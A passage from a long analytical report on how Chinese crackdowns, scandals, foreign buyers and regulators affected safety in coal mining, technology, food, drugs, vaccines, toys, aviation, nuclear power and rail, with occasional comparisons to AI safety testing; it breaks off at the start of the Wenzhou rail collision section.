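Beijing's campaign to clean its air for the 2008 Olympics is one of the clearest tests of what crackdowns achieve, because it had a known end date and researchers could check the results against satellite data. Before the Games, the government closed or moved factories and restricted traffic. *The Promise of Beijing* (Chen, Jin, Kumar and Shi, 2013) analysed the official air pollution index from 2000 to 2009 and compared it with satellite measurements. The air did improve during the Games and for a short time afterwards, but a significant part of the improvement had gone by October 2009.

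A temporary improvement can still save lives. He, Fan and Zhou (2016) used the same Olympic measures to study deaths in Chinese cities, and estimated that a 10% fall in particle pollution reduced monthly death rates by about 8%. The fall in reported coal mining deaths before provincial political meetings may also reflect lives saved, but this is harder to verify.

The same offences can also recur in the same place after a crackdown. In 2005 Shanxi closed 2,203 illegal mines and detained 293 officials, according to *Shanxi Authorities Arrest 293 Officials for Illegal Coal Mine Investments* (2005), from the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC). Investigators found that 950 officials held illegal shares in coal mines. In 2026 the province was again looking for illegal coal and corrupt officials.

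But coal mining in Shanxi was still far safer in 2026 than it had once been, partly because so many small mines had closed. Campaigns closed many of them, and those closures lasted because a sealed pit with no owner cannot quietly resume work the way a mine with a false door can. Campaigns therefore seem to work best when they physically remove a danger or change the industry's structure, and worst when they depend on inspectors staying vigilant.

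The threat of permanent closure can encourage deception. During a national drive in 2005, the State Council ordered unsafe mines to suspend work until inspectors certified them. According to the CECC, the work safety chief complained that some managers had given false figures for gas venting to avoid permanent closure.

### The crackdown on technology companies

From 2020 to 2022 the government ran a campaign against Chinese internet companies for reasons other than physical safety. The companies had grown for years under light regulation, and the leadership had begun to worry about their size, their treatment of smaller businesses and their influence over information. In November 2020, regulators made a last-minute decision to halt the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments and lending company. They later fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and opened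 a cybersecurity investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States.

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that the leadership acted because it felt strong. The economy grew by 8.4% in 2021, Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition, and many in the Party thought China had largely caught up with the United States in AI. The government therefore expected the economy to withstand strict regulation. It even destroyed most of the for-profit tutoring industry, which was worth tens of billions of dollars.

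The legal scholar Angela Zhang gives a more general explanation in *High Wire* (2024). Power in China is concentrated at the top, so regulators follow the leadership's priorities. While the leaders want growth, agencies hesitate to challenge successful companies, and the companies lobby to keep it that way. Problems build up, and the leaders may not realize how serious they are until a crisis or public anger forces them to act. Each agency then wants to show loyalty and extend its authority, so several may attack the same companies at once, and the companies are too weak politically to resist in court. The crackdown may be harsher than the leaders intended. When investors flee and growth suffers, the leaders signal restraint, and the agencies become lenient again.

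Zhang's account fits the coal campaign quite well. Local officials tolerated Liushenyu while coal was in demand, Xi's instructions made leniency dangerous, and mines that had committed no known offence then cut production out of caution. Coal prices played the role that falling share prices had played for technology companies. The account fits less well in one respect. The central government had been campaigning against hidden workings for three years before the explosion, so ignorance at the top cannot explain why they survived. Van der Kamp's emphasis on disobedient local officials explains their survival better.

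### What ended the technology crackdown?

China's economy grew only 3.1% in 2022, according to Singer and Sheehan, who also describe a property crisis, protests against pandemic lockdowns and youth unemployment that reached 21.3% in June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, and the Chinese leadership concluded that China's AI companies had fallen behind America's.

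But ChatGPT cannot have started the retreat, which began eight months before its release. In March 2022, after a collapse in Chinese technology shares, a State Council committee under Vice-Premier Liu He promised to finish the "rectification" of large internet platforms as soon as possible. Pressure from the economy and the markets seems to have ended the crackdown, while the AI race gave the government a reason not to resume it. The crackdown wound down slowly. Regulators fined Didi about $1.2 billion in July 2022 and Ant nearly $1 billion a year later, by which time most observers considered the campaign over.

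Some of the controls outlasted the crackdown. Singer and Sheehan note that it gave the CAC experience with AI companies and produced a compulsory register of algorithms, which the agency later adapted for generative AI. But when the CAC proposed very strict rules for chatbots in April 2023, scholars and companies objected, and the version it published three months later was much softer.

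## What changed after the food, drug and toy scandals?

Scandals over milk, medicines and toys made some Chinese products much safer, mainly those that a foreign buyer or a specialised regulator could reject before anyone used them. Exported toys and new drugs are the clearest examples. Ordinary food has improved less, and as recently as August 2025 inspectors found far too much antibiotic in pork from China's largest meat company.

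### How melamine beat the protein test

Chinese dairies rejected milk with too little protein, so anyone who watered milk down had to hide the drop in protein. The usual Kjeldahl test estimates protein by measuring nitrogen, which all protein contains, and multiplying by a fixed factor. But the test cannot distinguish protein nitrogen from other nitrogen, as *Voltamperometric Discrimination of Urea and Melamine Adulterated Skimmed Milk Powder* explains.

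Melamine, a cheap chemical used in plastics and glues, is two-thirds nitrogen by weight. The usual factor for converting nitrogen to protein in milk is 6.38, so one gram of melamine registers as about 4.25 grams of protein. A trader who adds one litre of water to four litres of milk has five litres to sell, but if the milk had 30 grams of protein per litre, it now has 24. Adding 1.4 grams of melamine per litre brings the reading back to 30.

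*The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009), a paper by World Health Organization (WHO) staff, reports that people deliberately added melamine to milk at the stations that collected it from farms. Official tests found up to 2,563 milligrams of melamine per kilogram in infant formula from Sanlu, one of China's largest dairy companies. The highest level was enough to raise the protein reading by about 1.1 percentage points.

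An earlier scandal may have made the protein reading more important. Tam and Yang's *Food Safety and the Development of Regulatory Institutions in China* cites a 2004 case in which babies starved on formula that contained very little protein. Checking protein was a sensible response, but the test counted nitrogen from any source as protein. Regulators also had a warning from 2007, when suppliers used melamine in the same way in pet food sold in the United States.

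After the milk scandal, China set limits for melamine and began testing for it. The test detects only melamine, so a cheat can switch to another substance. Urea also raises the nitrogen reading used to estimate protein, and Chinese inspectors later had to look for protein extracted from leather scraps. A more robust method uses acid to separate the milk protein, then measures the nitrogen only in that protein. AI safety tests have the same weakness as the melamine test if a developer can train a model to pass them without making it safer.

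The government also made cheating less tempting. In 2010 it lowered the minimum protein content of raw milk from 2.95% to 2.8%, so farmers with poorly fed cows could meet the standard more easily without adding anything to the milk. Critics complained that big dairies had shaped the new standard to suit themselves.

### Who knew about the milk?

| Date | Who found out | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
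| December 2007 | Sanlu | Parents complain that babies are ill |
| June 2008 | Sanlu | Its products contain melamine |
| 16 July | Health ministry in Beijing | Gansu province reports more kidney disease in babies, most of them fed Sanlu formula |
| Early August | Fonterra, a New Zealand company that owned 43% of Sanlu, and the city government of Shijiazhuang, where Sanlu was based | Sanlu's formula is contaminated |
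| 8 September | Central government | New Zealand's prime minister alerts officials in Beijing |
| 9 September | Hebei provincial government | Shijiazhuang finally reports the case |
| 11 September | The public | A Shanghai newspaper names Sanlu |

Sanlu waited about two months to tell the city that it had found melamine, and the city waited another month to tell the province. The Beijing Olympics were in August, and a food scandal would have embarrassed everyone involved. Sanlu asked the city in its report for help managing the media. An editor at Southern Weekend, a Guangzhou newspaper, later wrote that its reporters had known about the sick babies in July but could not publish the story before the Games.

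Most of the delay occurred locally, but the health ministry had a strong clue eight weeks before the public did. Fonterra spent a month trying to resolve the matter privately before it told its own government. Gossner and colleagues write that the Chinese authorities acknowledged the contamination and cooperated when the WHO asked for information in September.

By December the ministry had screened 22.4 million children and counted 294,000 cases, 51,900 hospital admissions and six deaths. The true number of cases was probably higher, because many parents had no reason to take their children to a doctor. In one group of children with kidney or urinary stones, only a quarter had symptoms. Babies who drank Sanlu's formula took in an estimated 40 to 120 times the tolerable daily amount of melamine.

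In January 2009 a court sentenced Sanlu's former head, Tian Wenhua, to life in prison. It sentenced two men to death for supplying melamine and contaminated milk, and the authorities executed them that November. Sanlu went bankrupt. Shijiazhuang's mayor and Party secretary lost their jobs, and the head of the national quality inspection agency resigned, although he held another senior post by the end of 2009.

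That agency had exempted leading dairy companies from routine inspection because of their good records. A week after the scandal broke, tests had found melamine in formula from 22 companies, and the agency ended the exemption. The Food Safety Law, which took effect in June 2009, banned such exemptions for all food. It also required national monitoring of food hazards, created a single set of compulsory standards and let consumers claim ten times the price of unsafe food. A 2015 revision raised the fines.

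The government also made the dairy industry easier to supervise by reducing the number of producers, as it did in coal mining. In 2011 regulators made every dairy company apply for a new licence and approved only 114 of 145 infant formula makers. From 2018 each formula needed the regulator's approval before sale, and each factory could normally make no more than nine formulas.

### The slow repair of drug regulation

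Zheng Xiaoyu ran the national drug regulator from 1998 to 2005. In 2007 a court found that he had taken bribes worth about 6.5 million yuan, mostly from drug companies that wanted approvals, and the government executed him that July. The regulator began re-examining about 170,000 drug approvals and tightened its rules for new ones.

After the execution, the agency still had too few skilled reviewers. By September 2015 it had a backlog of 22,000 applications, according to *Trends and Characteristics of New Drug Approvals in China, 2011–2021*. Many of the clinical trials supporting them were also unreliable. On 22 July 2015 the regulator, by then called the China Food and Drug Administration (CFDA), told companies to check their own trial data for 1,622 pending applications.

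Companies could withdraw an application without penalty until the CFDA told them it was about to inspect the trial. If inspectors then found fraud, the agency would refuse all of the company's applications for three years. This gave companies with fraudulent data a reason to withdraw before they were caught, much as a temporary amnesty might persuade mine owners to report hidden deaths.

By the end of June 2016, companies had withdrawn 1,193 of 1,429 applications, or 83%, as Fassbender (2016) reports in *CFDA*. The 1,429 excludes 193 of the 1,622 applications because their applicants had asked to submit reduced trial data or none. The CFDA said many companies had withdrawn because of missing records or poor procedures, and it disputed some media reports that 80% of China's trial data were fraudulent. The CFDA did not publish detailed inspection standards until November 2015, so companies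 also had to decide whether to withdraw without knowing how strict the inspectors would be.

The CFDA checked 117 of the remaining applications and rejected 30, or about a quarter, because of problems with the authenticity of the data. The companies that didn't withdraw had chosen to risk an inspection, so falsified data was probably at least as common among the withdrawn applications.

Some of the fraud was crude. The *Inspection Report for Drug Clinical Trial Data* (2016), from the agency's inspection centre (CFDI), describes a laboratory that supposedly completed an analysis by July 2010 on an instrument whose factory certificate was dated March 2011. An employee hired in August had signed temperature records going back to January.

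Most of the rejected applications relied on bioequivalence trials, which test whether a copy of a drug reaches the blood the same way as the original. Some testers had compared the copy with itself instead of with the original. Like the traders who put melamine in milk, they had found a way to pass a test with a product that might be substandard.

The recheck led to a permanent requirement that every drug application pass an on-site inspection of its trial before approval, according to Chen, Chen and Chen (2021), in *The appearance and increase in the quantity and proportion*. Companies began to spend more on their trials. The study found that hospital fees for a typical Chinese lung cancer trial rose by 86% between 2013–2015 and 2016–2018. Nearly three quarters of the increase paid for coordinators who help doctors run trials and keep records.

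More spending does not guarantee better data. Chen and colleagues warn that some coordinators were making medical assessments that doctors should have made. A later review, *Quality problems of clinical trials in China*, found 54 studies that described continuing problems in how researchers ran trials, including problems with consent, data recording and side effects. But the CFDA had also hired more reviewers and simplified its procedures, and it cleared the backlog by the end of 2017.

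### A vaccine scandal after the WHO's approval

In July 2018, acting on a tip from an insider, inspectors found that Changsheng, a vaccine company in the north-eastern city of Changchun, had falsified production records for its rabies vaccine. Regulators had already discovered in late 2017 that Changsheng had sold about 250,000 substandard doses of a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. The province fined it only 3.4 million yuan for that, and did not announce the fine until the rabies scandal broke.

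In response to public anger, the authorities then fined Changsheng 9.1 billion yuan over its rabies vaccine, more than 2,600 times the earlier fine. They also arrested the company's head and punished dozens of officials. Changsheng later went bankrupt.

The Vaccine Administration Law followed in 2019. It requires companies and clinics to keep electronic records that trace vaccines from factory to patient, and it requires vaccine makers to carry liability insurance. A company that sells fake vaccines can be fined up to 50 times their value.

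The WHO judged China's vaccine regulator functional in 2011 and again in 2014. Investigators later found that Changsheng's violations began in April 2014, so a regulator can pass an international assessment while a factory it supervises is committing fraud. In 2022 the WHO assessed the regulator under a newer system and rated it level 3 out of 4, meaning stable and well-functioning. This is good evidence that China now has competent staff and procedures for vaccines, but weaker evidence that they would catch another company falsifying its records, since inspectors needed a tip to catch Changsheng in 2018.

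Foreign regulators provided a separate check on drug trials. The European Medicines Agency told Fassbender that it had coordinated 12 inspections of trials in China since 2000 and that only one had found critical problems. Companies that wanted to sell in Europe may have been more careful or chosen better hospitals. But 12 inspections are too few to judge how reliable those trials were overall.

### What foreign buyers changed

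In the summer of 2007 the American company Mattel recalled about 20 million toys made in China. Most had small magnets that could come loose and seriously injure a child who swallowed them. Mattel later admitted this was a flaw in its own design. But more than two million had too much lead in their paint, which was the fault of Chinese factories and their suppliers.

One of those factories, Lee Der, had worked for Mattel for about 15 years. It had bought contaminated paint from a supplier run by a friend of one of its owners. That owner killed himself during the scandal. Mattel already had rules on lead, but it had relied too much on a trusted factory to follow them.

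The recalls led American buyers to check toys more carefully. Mattel began testing every batch of paint and samples from every production run. A 2008 American law required independent laboratories to test children's products and cut the lead limit for paint from 600 parts per million to 90. Toy recalls in the United States fell from 172 in the 2008 fiscal year to 34 in 2011, although most American toys still came from China. Recalls may have fallen partly because regulators had already found the worst products, but many factories must have improved to pass the new tests.

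Toys sold within China did not improve as quickly. In 2007 the government began requiring certification for several kinds of toys and created a recall system. In 2011 the environmental groups Greenpeace and IPEN bought 500 toys and other children's products in five Chinese cities and found worrying levels of at least one toxic metal in about a third of them.

The political scientist John Yasuda says in an interview, *China's Policy Failures*, that exported food is also safer than food for the home market. Exporters need licences that are hard to get, and they work closely with a small number of farms. Japanese buyers sometimes send their own inspectors to those farms. Exporters can also turn away most farmers, which companies that feed 1.4 billion people cannot do.

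### Does scale defeat food regulation?

In *Why Food Safety Fails in China*, Yasuda (2015) argues that China's food system is so hard to regulate mainly because of its size, challenging researchers who mostly blame corruption, local obstruction or a weak state. China has 200 to 300 million farmers, many with about half a hectare of land. Their produce may pass through several traders, a wholesale market and a processing plant, and one tainted batch can contaminate many other products on the way.

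If each farm has a 1% chance of breaking the rules on pesticides, a processor that mixes produce from ten farms has about a 10% chance of including at least one bad batch. With 100 farms, the chance is 63%. Merging farms would help, but the household registration system gives rural residents rights to particular plots, and attempts to move people off their land often lead to protests.

The bureaucracy is also too large to coordinate easily. In 2018 China moved food safety to a new agency, the State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees consumer products generally. Yasuda says the change left only a few people in charge of food safety and made coordination worse. Local inspectors get blame for scandals but no credit for preventing them.

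Yasuda asked inspectors in several towns whether they would close a factory with a 20% chance of causing a food safety incident, then raised the chance to 40%, 60% and 80%. Each time, they wanted to know whether the factory had actually done something wrong. An inspector who thinks this way will act after people fall ill, when much of the food may already have been eaten.

Yasuda has become more optimistic about the trend in food safety. An earlier policy memo, summarised in the Paulson Institute's *How China Can Fix Its Food Safety System*, argued that the system was getting worse, citing a 22% rise in food complaints from 2010 to 2011. In the later interview, Yasuda thinks conditions have improved because companies take more responsibility for their suppliers and consumers know more. Complaints may have risen because consumers were better informed.

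### Cooking oil in fuel tankers

The 2024 cooking-oil scandal only partly fits Yasuda's argument. On 2 July, Beijing News reported that tankers had carried fuel and then cooking oil without being washed in between. Sixth Tone's *Cooking Oil Scandal* (2024) reports that official investigators confirmed two cases involving about 68 tonnes of oil. One truck owner had forged a cleaning company's receipts, worth around 500 yuan. Consumers in Inner Mongolia had already bought more than 20 tonnes of the oil.

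The supply chain involved oil producers, logistics firms, truck owners, drivers and buyers, each of whom could assume that someone else had checked the tank. DW reported that China had guidelines for transporting cooking oil but no compulsory standard, and that the media called the practice an "open secret".

But scale does not explain why the two producers, a subsidiary of the state grain reserve company Sinograin and a large private company called Hopefull, failed to check. Both loaded the trucks themselves, so they could have inspected the tanks and demanded proof of cleaning without tracing anything back to millions of farms. Hopefull's truck had unloaded fuel just three days earlier.

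Shine's *China slaps heavy fines, charges in edible oil transport scandal* reports that the authorities fined seven companies a total of about 11 million yuan. A compulsory standard requiring dedicated tankers for cooking oil took effect in February 2025. The standard makes cheating easier to spot because inspectors no longer have to find out whether someone washed a tank.

Seven central agencies investigated the case, and a nationwide check found no similar ones, according to *State Council's Food Safety Office Reports on Investigation and Handling* (Caixin, 2024). This does not show that the practice was rare, because the check began after the story broke. Other truck owners had time to clean their tanks, and nobody could test oil that people had already eaten. The public also had less chance to look for more cases. A truck-tracking app had helped expose the tankers, but censors then blocked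 some searches about the scandal, according to the human rights group HRIC (2024).

### Pork that passed the company's own tests

In 2011, state television found that a plant owned by Shuanghui, China's largest meat processor, was buying pigs fed the banned drug clenbuterol, and the company promised to test every pig. In August 2025, a provincial inspection found that pork from a Shuanghui subsidiary contained 7,700 micrograms of the antibiotic lincomycin per kilogram, 38.5 times the limit. The province published the result almost nine months later, in May 2026, according to *Four Months After Its Apology, Shuanghui Finally "Sincerely" Accepts Its Punishment* (Hao, 2026).

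The subsidiary first disputed whether the sample was genuine. When that failed, Shuanghui apologised but stressed that tens of thousands of batches had passed its own tests. That figure was actually the number of pigs tested, which amounts to much less meat, and regulators later fined the company two million yuan for the false claim. In June the central government sent in a team that included the police, according to Xinhua's *China handles food safety violation after excessive antibiotics found in Wangkui Shuanghui* (2026).

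Farmers had probably given the pigs too much medicine or sold them too soon after treatment. An industry insider quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese Local Gov'ts Fine Shuanghui, Its Execs USD19 Million* (2026) blamed the lack of shared records among farms, transporters and slaughterhouses. This supports Yasuda's argument. But regulators also found that Shuanghui had too few qualified food safety managers and had not followed its own testing rules, problems that a company of its size could easily have fixed.

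In October 2026 local authorities imposed penalties of 129 million yuan in the Shuanghui case, including 56 million on four executives personally. Chen Qijie (2026) calculates in *Shuanghui Fined 129 Million Yuan* that the penalties would cost the company only about 1.25% of its 2025 profit. But two of the executives had to pay almost three times their annual salaries, which gives them far more reason than the company's shareholders to care about the next inspection.

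### Which pressures lasted?

Fear of punishment was the least reliable safeguard. Sanlu received its first complaints five months after Zheng's execution. The sentences in the milk case did not stop Shanghai Panda, another dairy company caught in 2008, from using recalled milk powder in new products in 2009. Changsheng's managers knew about both cases. Severe punishment probably deterred some people, but those who expected to escape detection had little reason to change.

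Courts did even less for the victims. Judges initially put lawsuits against Sanlu on hold, and most families received modest payments from a compensation fund instead. Police detained several parents who tried to publicise the case. In 2010, a court sentenced Zhao Lianhai, a father who had organised a support group, to two and a half years in prison. Buyers can claim ten times the price of unsafe food, which has encouraged people to look for illegal products and sue the shops, but many of these claims are about labels.

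Consumers had more influence, at least over infant formula. Parents bought so much foreign formula that in 2013 Hong Kong limited travellers leaving the territory to two cans each, and Chinese brands took about a decade to recover. After the tanker scandal, Emerald Expert Briefings' *China's edible oil scandal will dent consumer trust* (2024) predicted that shoppers would turn to imported oil and home oil presses. But consumers can't taste melamine or lincomycin, so they usually react only after someone else exposes the problem. Buying a foreign brand doesn't guarantee safety either. In June 2026 the market regulator summoned Walmart's Chinese subsidiary over food safety problems at its Sam's Club stores, according to Xinhua's *China's market regulator summons Walmart China over Sam's Club food safety issues* (2026).

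Foreign buyers and specialised regulators had the most lasting effect because they could block a product before it reached the public. A toy factory that failed an American test lost the order, and after 2015 a drug company with bad trial data could lose years of work. Unlike a crackdown, both pressures continued after the scandals left the news. But foreign buyers mainly protected their own customers, while drug and formula regulators protected people in China. Chinese AI companies with many foreign users may feel some of the same pressure, but only if those users can tell whether a model is safe.

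## How did aviation, nuclear power and high-speed rail become safer?

Chinese airlines were among the world's most dangerous in the 1990s and among its safest by 2007. No Chinese nuclear plant has had a known serious accident, and crashes have killed very few people on China's high-speed trains since 2011. In each industry, the central government at some point limited growth for safety reasons. It has found this much harder to do in coal mining. Foreign companies and inspectors also helped, most of all in aviation.

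### Crashes and foreign help

The Los Angeles Times' *China's Aviation Agency Assailed on Safety* reports that five crashes in China, two of them involving helicopters, killed 310 people in the second half of 1992. The official press blamed airlines for expanding hastily and letting pilots fly overtime to cope with a 30% rise in passengers.

In June 1994 an airliner crashed minutes after leaving Xi'an, killing all 160 people on board. Officials first blamed an engine explosion. Six months later they charged five mechanics with wrongly reconnecting part of the autopilot, according to *How China Turned Around A Dismal Air-Safety Record* (Pasztor, 2007).

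About a week after the crash, Boeing began offering free safety courses to hundreds of Chinese air traffic controllers and airline staff. Its executives worried that more Chinese accidents would hurt sales. Boeing and later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also helped China rewrite its aviation rules. The FAA was starting to assess how well other countries supervised their airlines, and Chinese officials knew that a bad result could limit Chinese airlines' flights to the United States.

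Foreign advice alone did not stop the crashes. Fuller notes in *China's Air Safety Overhaul* that crash rates stayed high in the late 1990s while the airlines kept expanding. In April 2002, an Air China jet hit a hillside near Busan, South Korea, killing 129 people. The captain had lost sight of the runway and kept descending, and the first officer, who had flown as copilot on that type of aircraft only twice before, warned him too late. A few weeks later, a passenger who had bought several life insurance policies set fire to a China Northern plane, and 112 people died.

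### Slower growth and outside audits

After the 2002 crashes, the leadership put Yang Yuanyuan, an experienced airline pilot, in charge of the Civil Aviation Administration of China. They told him to meet world safety standards or expect another shake-up. The 2008 Olympics served as an informal deadline.

The aviation administration regulated the industry's economics as well as its safety, so it could decide how fast airlines grew. Even before Yang took over, it had threatened to stop deliveries of new aircraft until the airlines took a multi-year safety plan seriously. Yang restricted the creation of new airlines and warned that airlines that failed to meet requirements would have to leave the market. The administration also required pilots to have more experience before they could carry passengers or become captains, even though China expected to need nearly 9,000 new pilots within a few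 years.

Traffic grew by 19.5% in the first half of 2007, and Yang said publicly that China did not have the staff or facilities to support such fast growth. William Voss, the head of the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, wrote in AeroSafety World's *President's Message* (2007) that China was holding safety constant and letting growth vary, while other countries did the reverse. Voss was not a neutral judge, since the foundation had given Yang an award the year before. The administration slowed the boom but did not end it. Chinese airlines had 1,039 aircraft at the end of 2006, twice as many as ten years earlier, and about 3,900 by the end of 2020.

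Yang also let outsiders look for problems. When a small jet crashed into a frozen lake in Inner Mongolia in November 2004, foreign investigators reached the site within hours and later found that the crew had probably failed to deal with ice on the wings. China then allowed the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, to audit all its airlines and eventually release the findings. Chinese managers spent three months at a time training in the United States, partly with airlines and aircraft manufacturers.

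Regulators also needed to hear about mistakes that had not yet killed anyone. In the United States, pilots and mechanics who report a mistake get some protection from punishment. Chinese staff were afraid to report, and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding told Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, that China dealt with this by increasing the punishment for not reporting. This account rests on Ding's early interviews, but it fits the earlier mine example, in which a larger penalty for concealment gave people more reason to be honest. Such a penalty works better for planes than for mines because aircraft carry recorders and Chinese airlines routinely download the flight data, so a pilot who hides a hard landing is likely to be found out.

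### How much safer did flying become?

Boeing calculated in 2007 that Chinese airlines' accident rate had improved roughly tenfold since the mid-1990s. Part of that improvement reflected a worldwide trend. At the 1996 accident rate, the world would have had 30 major accidents in 2006, but it had 11, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007). China's rate therefore improved almost four times as much as the world's.

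| Period | Hours flown by Chinese airlines | Fatal crashes | Hours per fatal crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | about 10 million | about 11 | about 0.9 million |
| November 2004 to August 2010 | 21.5 million | 1 | 21.5 million |
| August 2010 to March 2022 | about 100 million | 1 | about 100 million |

The flight hours for the 1990s are a rough estimate that assumes an average of 400 aircraft, each flying 2,500 hours a year. The crash count is based on Pasztor's "nearly a dozen". The hours for the later periods come from the aviation administration. The first of these periods ends with the 2010 crash at Yichun, which killed 44 people, and the second ends with the 2022 crash in Guangxi.

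Two crashes are a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain the record. The world's airlines had eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, according to IATA (2026). Chinese airlines made roughly 40 million flights between the crashes of 2010 and 2022. At the world's 2025 rate, they would be expected to have about eight fatal accidents, with about a one in 400 chance of having one or none. But American passenger airlines did about as well. Excluding small commuter planes, they had no crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025.

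Making Chinese aviation safer also made it less punctual. Yasuda says that China has some of the world's worst flight delays and that achieving a good safety record is much easier than balancing safety with capacity and efficiency. Controllers can make collisions less likely by leaving more space between planes, but this makes passengers wait longer.

### What is known about the China Eastern crash?

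On 21 March 2022, a China Eastern Boeing 737 flying from Kunming to Guangzhou dived from about 29,000 feet into a hillside in Guangxi, killing all 132 people on board. A month earlier, China's aviation administration had celebrated 100 million hours of flying without a fatal crash.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in the investigation because the plane was American. Its engineers repaired the damaged voice recorder and recovered all four audio channels in excellent quality. They gave the audio to China and, as usual, kept no copy, but they kept files from the flight data recorder.

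Fear of Landing's *Fuel Switches in the Cutoff Position on China Eastern flight 5735* traces what happened to the findings:

| Date | What the authorities published |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | China issues a preliminary report |
| March 2023 | China calls the accident "very complicated and extremely rare" |
| March 2024 | China reports that the crew's qualifications, maintenance, weather and cargo were in order |
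| March 2025 | Nothing |
| May 2025 | China refuses a citizen's request for a progress report, citing national security and social stability |
| March 2026 | Nothing |
| 29 April 2026 | The NTSB gives its data report to a Chinese citizen who had requested it under American law |

The American report, dated July 2022, states that the fuel switches for both engines moved from "run" to "cutoff" while the plane was cruising. The switches lock in place, so someone almost certainly moved them on purpose. The data also show the control columns pushed forward and the control wheels swinging back and forth. The recorder lost power at about 26,000 feet, so it did not record the rest of the dive.

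Jeff Guzzetti, a former American accident investigator, told the New York Times that the movements looked intentional and that the erratic control wheel suggested a struggle. John Cox, a safety consultant and retired pilot, agreed that the commands came from the cockpit but thought the evidence of a struggle was inconclusive (*Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash*, 2026, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer). Three pilots were in the cockpit, and the published data do not show who moved the switches. The voice recording might, but China has not released it.

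China Eastern's 2022 crash is weak evidence of poor regulation, since pilots have deliberately crashed airliners in other countries too, and the airline tightened its cockpit rules soon afterwards (Fortune, 2022). China's silence about the crash is more worrying. By 2026 the United States had told the Chinese public more about the country's worst air disaster in decades than China had. After a copilot killed 150 people in the 2015 Germanwings crash, French investigators published their final report within a year, and other airlines could use it to review how they screen pilots. China has shown that it can be similarly open. Foreign observers praised its aviation officials in 2007 for having no secrets about safety, and in 2012 it published a report on the Yichun crash that blamed the captain.

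### Nuclear power: imported reactors, foreign reviewers

China connected its first nuclear power reactor to the grid in 1991. It later bought French, Canadian, Russian and American designs, which came with foreign safety standards and training. The operators of the French-designed plant at Daya Bay had another reason to be careful, because about a million people in nearby Hong Kong had signed a petition against the plant.

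The National Nuclear Safety Administration, founded in 1984, licenses and inspects China's nuclear plants. It is part of the environment ministry, while a few large state-owned groups own the plants. The plants are also members of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry set up after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Engineers from other operators visit a plant, compare it with the best plants and give their findings to its managers in confidence.

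China reports that none of its power reactors has had an event above level 1 on the international scale, which runs up to 7, but their operating history is too short to show much about the risk of a disaster. The world's reactors have had three disasters, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Chinese reactors have run for about 700. If they were as dangerous as the historical average, they would have had about a 90% chance of avoiding such a disaster.

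Smaller events and inspections are therefore more informative. Ding says that China often leads the world on safety measures in nuclear power and aviation. A 24-member team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, spent 12 days in China at the government's invitation and called the Chinese regulator strong, competent and trusted, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Like the WHO's favourable reviews of vaccine regulation before the Changsheng scandal, the visit was a better test of the regulator's procedures than of honesty at any one plant.

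The IAEA review team was also concerned about staffing at the regulator, which will need many more trained people. China had 32 operating reactors at the previous review, in 2016, and 59 at this one, with 32 more under construction. The team also recommended a comprehensive programme to oversee safety culture, meaning the habits and attitudes that lead workers to stop and report a problem.

Doubts about the nuclear regulator's independence go back to at least 2009, when the authorities detained Kang Rixin, the president of China National Nuclear Corporation, over alleged bid-rigging for plant construction. Electricity Forum's *Rapid reactor expansion raises safety concerns* points out that none of Kang's publicly known decisions had made a plant dangerous. But the head of the regulator is a vice minister, and the corporation's president holds about the same rank, which makes it harder for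 an inspector to confront the company. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* takes the most pessimistic view, arguing that officials have put expansion ahead of safety and that regulators cannot keep up, though the halt after Fukushima is the best evidence against that.

### The halt after Fukushima

On 16 March 2011, five days after the earthquake that caused the Fukushima disaster, the State Council stopped approving new reactors and ordered inspections of every plant in operation or under construction. Approvals resumed only in October 2012, for a few coastal projects. New plants had to meet the latest international safety standards, and the government postponed all inland plants, where an accident could contaminate rivers that supply cities with drinking water. It had still not approved any inland plant by the end of 2025.

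After the Fukushima accident in Japan, China's leaders delayed new reactors for 19 months, although work continued on those already under construction. China had the world's largest nuclear construction programme at the time, and its leaders could have argued against a delay on the grounds that Chinese plants were newer than Fukushima's and faced a smaller risk from tsunamis.

China still had many reactor types after the halt. A commentary published by the Carnegie Endowment (2011) called it extremely dangerous to run so many at once, because each has its own parts, procedures and weaknesses. The Nautilus Institute attributed this variety to too little coordination among the provinces, state companies and foreign suppliers that planned the plants. China later concentrated on fewer designs, but the old reactors will run for decades. Approvals also sped up again, to ten or more reactors a year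 from 2022 to 2025.

### Damaged fuel at Taishan

The Taishan plant in Guangdong province has two French-designed reactors. China General Nuclear (CGN) owns most of it, and the French utility EDF owns 30%. In June 2021 CNN reported that Framatome, an EDF subsidiary that had helped build the plant, had warned the US government of an "imminent radiological threat" there. Framatome was asking for permission to use American technical knowledge to help, because the United States had put CGN on an export blacklist.

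The problem was real but much smaller than that phrase suggests. Two days after CNN's report, the Chinese regulator said that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods had damaged cladding, the metal tube that holds the uranium. Radioactive gas had leaked into the cooling water, which stayed inside the reactor. The regulator denied Framatome's claim that it had raised the limits on radiation outside the plant to avoid a shutdown.

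The two owners disagreed about what to do next. EDF said in July that it would have shut down a French reactor in the same condition to examine the fuel. CGN kept their reactor running for another week, then shut it down for more than a year.

In a 2019 white paper, *Nuclear Safety in China*, published by China Daily, China's government claims to release information about nuclear incidents promptly. But the details of the Taishan incident came out only after a foreign partner had alerted a foreign government and a journalist had found out. If the plant had had no foreign owner, the public would have had one fewer way to learn of the incident. Still, nobody was hurt, and the operator gave up a year of electricity from one of the world's largest reactors.

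### The Wenzhou collision

On the evening of 23 July 2011, one high-speed train ran into the back of another on a viaduct near Wenzhou, in Zhejiang province. Four carriages fell off the viaduct. The crash killed 40 people and injured 172.

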